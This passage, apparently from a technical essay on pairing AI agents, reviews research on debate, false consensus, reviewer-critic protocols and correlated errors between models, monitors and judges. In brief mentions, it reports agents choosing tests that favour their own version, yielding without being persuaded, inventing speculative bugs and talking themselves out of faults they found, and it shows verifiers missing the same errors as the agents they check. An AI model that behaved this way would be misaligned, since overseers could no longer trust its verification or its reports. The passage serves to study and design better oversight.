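| Multiple choice, many subjects | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| Multiple choice, many subjects | Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 |
| Multiple choice, many subjects | Sequential rule | 94.2% | 32 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. On mathematics, the rule nearly always stopped the debate after one round, which took fewer calls than five rounds but not fewer than a simple vote. On the multiple-choice questions, the judge gave high scores whether the agents had converged on a right answer or a wrong one. The total therefore hardly changed, and 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit.

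In both tests the agents mostly agreed, so the only evidence that the rule helps agents that are stuck comes from simulation. Even when it works, the rule only detects that they are stuck, and someone else has to choose between their answers. It also needs a judge, so a pair that uses it already has a third agent.

### Who or what makes the decision

Giving one agent the final say ends every stalemate with almost no extra work. But if the first agent's answer always wins, the pair is right exactly as often as that agent would be alone. For two equally accurate peers, that is no better than choosing between their answers by coin toss. The second agent helps only if it persuades the first to fix a wrong answer more often than to abandon a right one.

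Giving one agent final say provides an owner for the work, which Cursor's equal agents lacked. However, everything may then have to wait for that owner. Cursor once had an "integrator" agent check and combine all the changes, but it held up hundreds of workers, and the company removed it. A pair would have a much shorter queue, but the executor would still have to wait for each decision.

When two of Cursor's workers changed the same file, they were bad at combining their changes, and usually one overwrote the other's work or abandoned its own. Cursor now gives such conflicts to a neutral third agent. That agent has to read both workers' changes, which uses extra tokens, and it may miss the same problems they do.

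Combining two edits is also easier than deciding between two designs. As Lin puts it, "merge tooling can't fix a disagreement." Cursor has its agents write each design decision in a shared document and link the code that depends on it to that document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the links carry the result to the affected code. In a pair, a written decision would at least keep the agents from reopening the same question whenever one edits the file.

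A third agent that only adds a vote may not break the tie, because three agents can give three different answers, as they did in Wang and Yang's experiment.

An outside test is better than a vote for settling a disagreement about facts because its result doesn't depend on which agent argues more persuasively. But somebody has to write the test, and it settles only what it measures. For example, a test that shows the link failing after 31 minutes doesn't show whether 30 minutes was the right limit. An agent that chooses the test may also choose one that favours its own version, as the Rust agent tried to do. The harness can reduce this risk by requiring both agents to approve the test before either sees a result.

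Requiring every change to pass tests slows work more than using tests to settle particular disputes. When Cursor required completely correct code before each change, a single typo could halt the whole system. Agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests having an agent clean up a copy of the code before release.

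**A human** should decide when the goals conflict, because people set those goals. This takes up the person's attention and keeps the agents waiting. The Decoder, in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened. People who already step in that often have little time for extra questions, and even two fairly accurate peers can disagree on about a third of questions. The harness can run tests first and send a person only the disputes that the tests cannot settle. It can also have the agents reduce each dispute to one choice, such as whether links should last 30 minutes or a day, which a person can decide in seconds without reading a long argument.

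## When two agents agree too easily

A harness can prevent many stalemates by pushing the agents to agree, but agents that agree too readily may reach a false agreement, in which they settle on an answer without the evidence to support it. One agent may give way to a confident reply, or both may endorse a finding that neither has checked. Suppose one agent objects that a password-reset link works twice, the other replies that the server prevents this, and the first withdraws its objection. The log now shows two approvals, although nobody has tried a link twice. A false agreement is harder to notice than a stalemate because it looks like independent confirmation, while a stalemated exchange visibly fails to end.

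### What agreement is worth after a dispute

If two peers each answer 80% of two-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are right on 94% of the questions where they agree before talking. Suppose they then discuss the questions where they disagree, and the less confident agent always gives way. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, they end up agreeing on every question, but only half of the answers they reached through discussion are right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, makes the more general point that persuasion alone raises the agents' confidence without adding evidence. If a harness keeps only the final answers, nobody can tell which agreements came before the discussion, so it should save each agent's first answer.

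In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often discussion ends in a shared error. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B questions in eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. The three models answered separately, then revised their answers three times after reading summaries of one another's reasoning. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. On 469 of those (23.9%), they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was highest in law, at 34.8%, and lowest in mathematics, at 12.1%.

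In the same counts, agreement was much less reliable when it followed a dispute. The models agreed from the start on 2,195 questions and ended up unanimously wrong on 117 of them, about 5%. When they agreed only after a dispute, they were wrong about a quarter of the time. Models disagree more often on hard questions, which explains part of the difference.

Discussion helped overall in this experiment. Majority-vote accuracy rose in every subject between the first answers and the last, for example from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering. In some of the 469 cases, all three models may have been wrong from the start. The danger is in acting on an answer just because all the models agree on it.

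Pitre and colleagues found that in 13.5% of their debates, an agent in the minority began with the right answer but failed to change the group's answer. Such an agent succeeded in only 5.8%. On ethical questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%. An agent in a pair can't be outnumbered, so it may keep its answer more often.

They also compared failed debates with successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%. Premature consensus, their term for agreeing before checking, appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Agents that agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely as agents in comparable debates to ignore a tool's result later. A model assigned these labels. Agreement on a wrong answer may look more premature than agreement on a right one, although the researchers hid the outcome when labelling the successful debates. The comparison doesn't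 show that early agreement caused the failures.

An agent that gives way may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the internal activity of models as they yielded to a unanimous majority and stated its answer. In all four models tested, it found traces of the premise behind the agent's original answer. The traces remained even when the agent's earlier answer was hidden from it. But the agents also represented the premise behind the majority's answer, so the traces don't prove that an agent still believed its original answer. Strengthening the original premise inside the model made agents return to their original answer in only the two Qwen models. An agent's stated agreement is therefore weak evidence that the other agent's argument was good.

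### Deciding whether to act on an agreement

Wang and colleagues propose a check at the end of the discussion, which they call Conformal Social Choice. It works in four steps:

1. Each model gives a probability for every option, and a program averages them.
2. On separate questions with known answers, the program finds a cutoff that the right answer's average probability reaches about 95% of the time.
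3. For a new question, the program keeps every option whose average probability reaches the cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

When the new questions resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, the options kept will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. This guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so when only one answer is left, it may be right less than 95% of the time. The guarantee also holds only if the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, rather than letting the system stop as soon as one option remains.

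The cutoff depends heavily on how often the models are confidently wrong. After the last round it was 26% in mathematics but only 0.3% in law, because the models sometimes gave the right legal answer almost no probability. In law, an average of 6.9 options remained, so a person still has to do most of the work.

In the last round, the models agreed unanimously on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of them. The method would have sent 81.9% of the wrong answers to a person (its detection rate, in the terms used for a verifier), along with 31.9% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). A person would see about 39% of the agreed answers, and the error rate among the rest would be about 4%, compared with 15% among all the agreed answers. Results varied widely by subject. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers and 95.9% of the right ones, so it barely distinguished them. In mathematics,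 it caught only 11.4% of the wrong answers.

A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading answer had an average probability of at least 95%, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. The more elaborate method adds a guarantee and a shortlist for the person who decides. Either rule could work with two agents, but both assume a fixed set of options, and setting a reliable cutoff requires past questions with known answers, neither of which exists for a new password-reset page.

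### Facts that only one agent has

Agents can also agree too early because the deciding facts never come up. This can happen in what psychologists call a hidden profile, where the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis of many experiments with people, which found that groups spent much more time discussing facts everyone knew than facts only one member knew.

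Anthropic's experiment used this design with four agents and 400 runs per model. The agents had only two options, and groups of every model except Mythos 5 did worse than a coin flip would have. For a group to succeed, the agent with a decisive fact had to recognise its importance and press it, and the others had to give it more weight than their apparent consensus.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) investigated which part goes wrong. In one of its 65 tasks, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that one town is reachable by a bridge and has hotels ready with supplies. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two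 facts.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The researchers then changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share facts and question the favourite | 80.0% | 72.7% |
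| Agents disclose everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly because they didn't share them. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 agents prompted to share all their information still chose correctly only 46.7% of the time.

The third row of the table gives a short protocol that a pair of agents could copy. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Li and colleagues did not test the two instructions separately. Full disclosure required no objections and worked even better, which suggests that sharing the facts accounts for much of the gain.

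Appointing a dissenter is less reliable. When one of four agents was told to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. These models are all older than Mythos 5, and the smallest group had three members, so it is unknown how large either effect would be in a pair of current agents.

Making agents more stubborn in general has a drawback too, because an agent that distrusts every claim made by only one member of a group will ignore the member who has the decisive fact. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes and make similar decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. An agent that believed too readily would follow the liar, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar by comparing them. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly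 about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

### A reviewer and a critic

*Adversarial Review*, by Eric Qiu and Joyce Gill, documents false agreement in code review and tests a rule against it. Its protocol uses three agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The executor writes the code, and the other two argue about it:

1. The executor produces a version of the code, which nobody may edit during the review.
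2. The reviewer reads it and lists the faults.
3. The critic, starting with a fresh context, checks whether those faults are real and whether the reviewer missed any.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers with a revised review. They exchange text until they agree or have gone five rounds.
5. The executor edits the code to address the review, and the new version goes through the same steps.

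The work is finished only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong and the critic immediately agrees. Freezing the code keeps the agents from rewriting it before they agree on what is wrong with it.

Qiu and Gill built up to this design one element at a time, using 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard.

| Method | Agents | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
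| Executor alone | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Executor reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

In MARS, an earlier system, three reviewers work without seeing each other's reviews, and a fourth agent weighs their arguments. The reviewer and critic did better with fewer agents. The paper attributes this to their interaction, but some of the gain may come from extra revisions. The executor revised its code once with one or two separate reviewers, and at most twice with MARS. With the reviewer and critic, it revised again whenever the previous review had found a fault.

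### When the critic gives way

The same protocol did worst when the task was to produce a good review. SWE-PRBench contains 100 real code changes and the comments human reviewers made on them. Another model, GPT-5.2, judges which of an agent's comments match the human ones. The F1 score here rewards finding the human comments and penalises unmatched ones. The reviewer and critic scored 0.457, below a single reviewer at 0.495, MARS at 0.501 and two separate reviewers at 0.503.

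In one review that Qiu and Gill describe, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The judge classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

In the other, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic pointed out a bug that the researchers later confirmed by hand. The reviewer rejected the objection without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final review left the bug out, although MARS had caught it. The protocol ended only when the two agreed, and the reviewer's confident reply was enough to get that agreement.

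The researchers then changed the prompts. The critic had previously chosen between agreeing and disagreeing, but now it had three options, each with a required response:

| The critic's verdict | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|
| Agrees | Keep every reported fault unchanged |
| Disagrees and cites code that contradicts a reported fault | Revise or drop the fault in light of that code |
| Has a doubt but can't cite code | Cite code that confirms the fault and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

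With these prompts, the score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

The rule is less even-handed than it sounds, because the new prompt also requires the reviewer to include any missed bug that the critic names, even if the critic cites no code for it. That instruction would have made the reviewer include the real bug in the second case, but also the speculative one in the first. Because the researchers changed only the prompts, nothing outside the agents checks that the cited code supports the claim.

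### Repairing real software

Qiu and Gill also tried the protocol on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. An agent has to edit the project so that it passes hidden tests. Here the executor ran the protocol itself from written instructions, with no program enforcing the steps. It solved 75.2% of the problems, compared with 71.6% for an agent working alone and 72.6% for MARS. The protocol used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

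One success involved a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, where clearing an axis also erased the settings that hid some of its labels. The single agent and MARS both left the faulty reset in place and tried to restore the settings afterwards. Their patches, of 45 and 50 lines, failed the tests. The reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The executor then changed the reset itself in about 20 lines, and that patch passed.

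In another case, the review caused a simple task to fail. The task was to add one option to a table-writing function in Astropy, an astronomy library. The single agent did it in 24 lines and passed the tests. Under the protocol, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The executor added a new function, removed an existing setting, and failed the tests. The agents had agreed on a plausible but irrelevant concern. A rule requiring cited code might not have stopped them, and the critic also needed to ask whether the concern was part of the task.

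### How strong the evidence is

*Adversarial Review* gives no margins of error, but the number of problems is enough for a rough calculation. The table shows the 95% margin for the difference between each pair of scores, calculated as if the two scores came from separate samples.

| Reviewer and critic compared with | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone, LiveCodeBench | +10 points | ±10 |
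| MARS, LiveCodeBench | +5 points | ±10 |
| Executor alone, SWE-bench Verified | +3.6 points | ±5.5 |
| MARS, SWE-bench Verified | +2.6 points | ±5.4 |

Only the first difference is about as large as its margin. Because all the methods attempted the same problems, comparing them problem by problem could give a firmer result. On SWE-bench Verified, the protocol solved 18 more problems than the single agent. That gain would be statistically significant if the two had different outcomes on fewer than about 85 of the 500 problems, but that number can't be worked out from the totals.

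For the review scores, the margin of error depends on how much the scores vary from one code change to the next. If they typically differ from the average by 0.25, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 0.035. The improvement from 0.457 to 0.533 would then be about two standard errors, and the 0.030 lead over two separate reviewers would be less than one standard error.

The researchers also wrote the new rule after studying failures on the 100 code changes, then scored it on the same 100. They revised the prompts only once, which limits how closely the rule could fit those examples, but the score of 0.533 is probably still somewhat too high. The other methods got no comparable revision, and a single reviewer told to support every comment with code might have improved just as much. The SWE-bench Verified run did not use the rule, so its results can't show whether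 the rule helps.

In that run, the protocol also required the executor to write a plan and have it reviewed before changing the code, while the single agent had no planning step. The plan had to identify the root cause and consider alternatives, which could have helped even without a critic. The researchers also didn't test a single agent with 4.5 times as many tokens.

Sonnet 4.5 is also older than any of the models in Anthropic's experiments, and newer models may give in less easily or need less review. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tests. A test that rejects correct code can make a good repair look like a failure, so small differences between methods are harder to trust.

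The account of the critic giving in is still useful because it shows a specific failure in a specific exchange. The evidence that the new rule fixes that failure is much weaker.

### What counts as an answer to an objection

A verifier with a veto can be persuaded in the same way, because it can always choose to approve. It reports a fault, the executor replies confidently, and the verifier withdraws the objection. Anthropic's evaluator persuaded itself, finding faults and then reasoning that they didn't matter.

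The protocol therefore has to specify what settles an objection and ensure that none is overlooked. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) describes a judge for disputes between agents that propose and criticise scientific hypotheses. The judge splits each criticism into separate demands and labels the reply to each as answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped. A harness could use the same labels to keep a review open while any demand remains unanswered.

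But that judge considers only whether a reply engages with the demand, not whether it is right. A reply counts as an answer if it addresses the demand and gives a reason. The reviewer that talked the critic out of a real bug had given a reason too, so its reply might have passed. The protocol also needs a standard of evidence, which will depend on the kind of objection. Suppose the verifier says that a password-reset link works twice:

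| The executor's reply | Does it settle the objection? |
|---|---|
| "The server takes care of that." | No |
| A line of code that deletes used links | Not yet, because the server may never run that line |
| A test in which the second click fails on the current version | Yes, if the test repeats the steps the verifier reported |
| A requirement that allows a link to work twice | Yes, if it comes from the user |

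Requiring the verifier to cite code works badly when the problem is missing code. If nothing limits how many reset emails a person can request, the verifier has no faulty line to cite, but it can request a hundred emails and record that all of them arrive. An evidence rule should therefore accept a reproducible test as well as quoted code.

Neither agent can prove or refute some concerns, such as whether a design will cope with ten times as many users. The prompts in *Adversarial Review* instruct the reviewer to find code that proves or refutes a concern, but don't cover the case where there is none, so a designer has to choose a default. Dropping such concerns lets real faults through, while blocking the work raises the false-alarm rate. A reasonable compromise is to send them to a person if the possible harm is serious, and otherwise to record them and continue.

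The harness can enforce part of the standard without another model. It can check that a quoted line exists in the current version, run the test that supposedly settles the dispute, and keep an objection open if it has neither a quoted line nor a test. It should also keep the original objection in the record after the verifier withdraws it, so a person who later finds the fault can see that an agent already reported it.

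## When both agents miss the same error

Some mail services open every link in an incoming message to check it for malware. If a password-reset link works only once, such a service uses it up before the user can click it. An executor that doesn't account for this will write a page that fails for those users, and a verifier that also overlooks it will approve the page. Two peers that both overlook it would build the same faulty page, so a debate between them wouldn't reveal the error. A second agent is therefore less useful when the two often fail on the same cases.

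### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem when they tried to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often such programs would fail on the same input, and their reasoning applies equally to agents.

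Let *h*(*x*) be the chance that an agent drawn at random from some population fails on case *x*. The population might be all possible runs of one model with one prompt. If we draw two agents separately, their failures on any single case are independent, so both fail on case *x* with probability *h*(*x*)². Averaging over all cases gives the joint failure rate:

mean of *h*² = (mean of *h*)² + variance of *h*

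This follows from the definition of variance, which is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The square of the mean is the product of the two agents' failure rates. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the cases, and it is never negative. So two agents drawn this way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly that often only if every case is equally hard.

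Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but both land tails slightly more often because they share the condition.

The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose *h* is 0.8 on 10% of cases and about 0.022 on the rest. Each agent then fails on 10% of all cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. Instead, both fail on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.0005, or 6.4%, so when one agent fails, the other fails too 64% of the time.

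Adding more copies helps little. In this example, a majority vote of three agents is wrong on 9.1% of cases, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. With five agents it is wrong on 9.4%, because the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong on the hard cases.

Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.003% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37% because nearly all the failures come from a few hard inputs.

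### Two different kinds of agent

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams build by different methods. For agents, the two kinds might be different models. If *A* and *B* have failure chances *h*ₐ(*x*) and *h*ᵦ(*x*), the joint failure rate is:

(mean of *h*ₐ) × (mean of *h*ᵦ) + covariance of *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ

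The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both kinds of agent, and negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. So a mixed pair, unlike two agents of the same kind, can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the table, each agent still fails on 10% of cases, and only the overlap between their hard cases changes.

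| Share of each agent's hard cases that are also hard for the other | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 6.4% |
| Half | 3.4% |
| A tenth, as expected by chance | 1.0% |
| None | 0.4% |

Littlewood and Miller's result is a reason to look for agents that differ from each other, but it guarantees little about any particular pair. Littlewood and colleagues know of no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they advise measuring how often versions fail together.

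The formula also applies to an executor and a verifier. Here *h*ₐ is the chance that the executor gets a case wrong, and *h*ᵦ is the chance that the verifier would overlook an error in it. If the same 10% of cases are hard for both, the verifier approves wrong work in 6.4% of all cases. It would catch 90% of errors spread evenly over the cases, but it catches only 36% of the errors the executor actually makes. A developer who tests the verifier by planting errors evenly could therefore greatly overestimate its detection rate.

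### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea on human programmers in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

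Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, their programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer could do this using the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. How often the mistake caused a failure depended on the rest of the code. One program failed 231 times because of it and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did.

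About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions, so the faults left after testing are disproportionately shared. Their hypothesis suggests a risk for coding pairs in which the verifier sees the work only after it has passed automated tests.

Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three separately written programs, using a majority vote, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the numbers don't transfer to agents. But the programmers made the same mistakes even though they worked separately, which suggests that two language models might too.

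### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of hundreds of models and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
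| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance rates differ because each Helm question has three wrong options, while most of the Hugging Face questions have nine.

These figures describe what happens once two models have both failed on a question, while Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives how often both fail. They matter for two peers because a harness that accepts matching answers can still detect a problem if the peers give different wrong answers. Suppose both peers fail on 6.4% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The harness would accept a wrong answer on about 3.8% of all questions, and on the other 2.6% the disagreement would at least show that something was wrong.

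Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree often simply by being right. Their measure, CAPA, is calculated in three steps:

1. Find how often the two models would choose the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it gives the options.
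2. Calculate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, assuming that they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and divide by the most that the difference could be.

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (90 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or about 0.46.

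### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Both research teams found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend appeared on both of their benchmarks and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

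Kim and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a pair contributes to matching wrong answers:

| Characteristic of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same underlying architecture | Not measured | +7.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On Helm, then, two strong models from different companies would typically share more errors than two average models from the same one.

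Part of this trend may come from faulty benchmarks. If a question's answer key is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Such cases could account for a larger share of the recorded errors of better models. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may choose the same nearly correct answer.

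Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so we can't assume that the trend has continued or that it holds for code. A program can also be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a question with ten options, which gives two agents more chances to make different errors.

### A judge that shares the error

Researchers call it self-preference when a model rates its own text higher than it deserves. Using a different model as the judge seems to avoid this. Goel and colleagues tested that idea with nine judges and 39 models answering 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to use their own knowledge to decide whether each written answer was correct. The researchers measured the models' actual accuracy with multiple-choice versions of the questions.

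In one example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

The same preference extended beyond the judge's own family. Across all the judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Some of that correlation reflected ability, because capable models resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. They don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores. A direct test would need two judges that differ in their errors but not in their ability, and Goel and colleagues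 say making such a pair is an open problem.

A judge can produce this pattern without favouring any model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same error. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It also lowered the scores of models better than the judge, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A weak verifier may similarly approve errors that it shares with a strong executor and reject correct work on tasks that it would have got wrong.

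### The same choices without an error

Agents can act alike. When Anthropic started 30 of them at once to build a game, 18 gave their branch, a separate line of changes to the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would both have used that name about 35% of the time.

This is evidence of similar behaviour rather than shared error, because there is nothing wrong with the name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile its own code. The agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. That is closer to evidence of shared error, but Anthropic doesn't say how many failures there were. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because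 they will have different contexts and won't all run on the same model.

### What each remedy removes

Two agents can resemble each other for several reasons, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

| What the agents share | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the assumptions in it | A fresh context for the verifier | Errors that the model finds plausible in any context |
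| A way of working | Different instructions | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Training | A model from another family | Errors common to most models |
| Reliance on a model's judgement | Tests and other tools that are not models | Anything that the test leaves out |
| A faulty description of the task | A person who checks the requirements | Errors in carrying them out |

Fresh context removes errors that depend on how the work happened to unfold, such as an early misreading of a file. Tandem computers did something similar with conventional software, running two identical copies of a program slightly out of step. In records cited by Littlewood and colleagues, the second copy let the system survive 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only when a program was in a particular state. But a fresh copy of a model has the same training, and *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their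 Own Errors* found that a model has trouble recognising its own wrong answers even when it sees them afresh.

Changing the input slightly is another easy option. In an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, researchers reran a program on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made it fail. Depending on the fault, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0% to 99%. Rewording an agent's task might likewise remove an error caused by the wording, but it won't fix an error caused by not knowing how mail services treat links.

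There is less evidence that giving the two agents different instructions helps. A 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that one model's programs varied less than those in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the randomness of its output did not solve this. So telling a verifier to be a security expert may change its tone more than it changes which errors it misses. Instructions that change what the verifier does are more promising. For example, a verifier that must send real reset emails through several mail services could discover the fault without knowing about it beforehand.

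Keeping the agents apart also has a drawback. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because this would have required restricting communication between software and system engineers, who help each other find errors in the requirements. A verifier in a fresh context may similarly lack the user's clarifications of the task. The harness can pass these on while withholding the executor's reasoning.

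### Using a model from another family

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from another family (a group of models that one developer builds from a common base). He worries that something in a shared environment, such as a text in the code repository, could make every copy of a model misbehave at the same time. He argues from recent incidents and does not measure how much protection another family would give.

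The figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that the protection is real but limited. On the Hugging Face questions, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures would still choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, roughly three times the chance rate. The three models in Wang and colleagues' experiment also came from different developers and still shared some wrong answers.

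Models from different companies may also be the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they know of no public connection between the two. A developer can check a potential verifier for such overlap by comparing its wrong answers with those of the working agent's model on an existing benchmark.

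Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Mixing models removed much of the overlap in firms' rejections but left far more than chance would. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used one model with one ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuitable, so a shared rejection wasn't necessarily an error.

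In this simulation, most of the benefit came from using different models at all. Choosing them from several companies instead of one added fairly little.

Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model improved more when the two models had made less similar errors before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

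None of these results measures what a coding pair gains when its verifier comes from a different model family than its executor. A direct test would give the same executor's work to two verifiers, one from the executor's family and one from another, and count the faults each misses and the false alarms each raises. The two verifiers would need to be equally accurate overall, because otherwise a difference in their results could be due to skill rather than family.

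### What a weaker partner costs

Two equally accurate agents are often impossible to find, because the best model from another family may be weaker. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a weaker partner can cancel the benefit of diversity. Even if the partner fails mostly on cases the first agent gets right, it may fail so often that it also misses many of the first agent's errors.

In the example above, the partner would have to be very weak to do worse than a copy. Two copies of the same agent both fail on 6.4% of cases. If the partner's failures are unrelated to the first agent's, the first agent also fails on 10% of the cases the partner fails on, so both fail on more than 6.4% of cases only if the partner fails on more than 64%.

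Disagreements in which the weaker agent is wrong do more harm. Suppose the first agent is right on 90% of cases, and its partner is either a copy of it or a different model that is right on only 70% and whose errors are unrelated to the first agent's. When exactly one agent is right, something has to choose between their answers, as in the earlier arithmetic for two peers.

| Partner | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Accuracy if 75% of those choices are right | If 95% are right |
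|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 6.4% | 7.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
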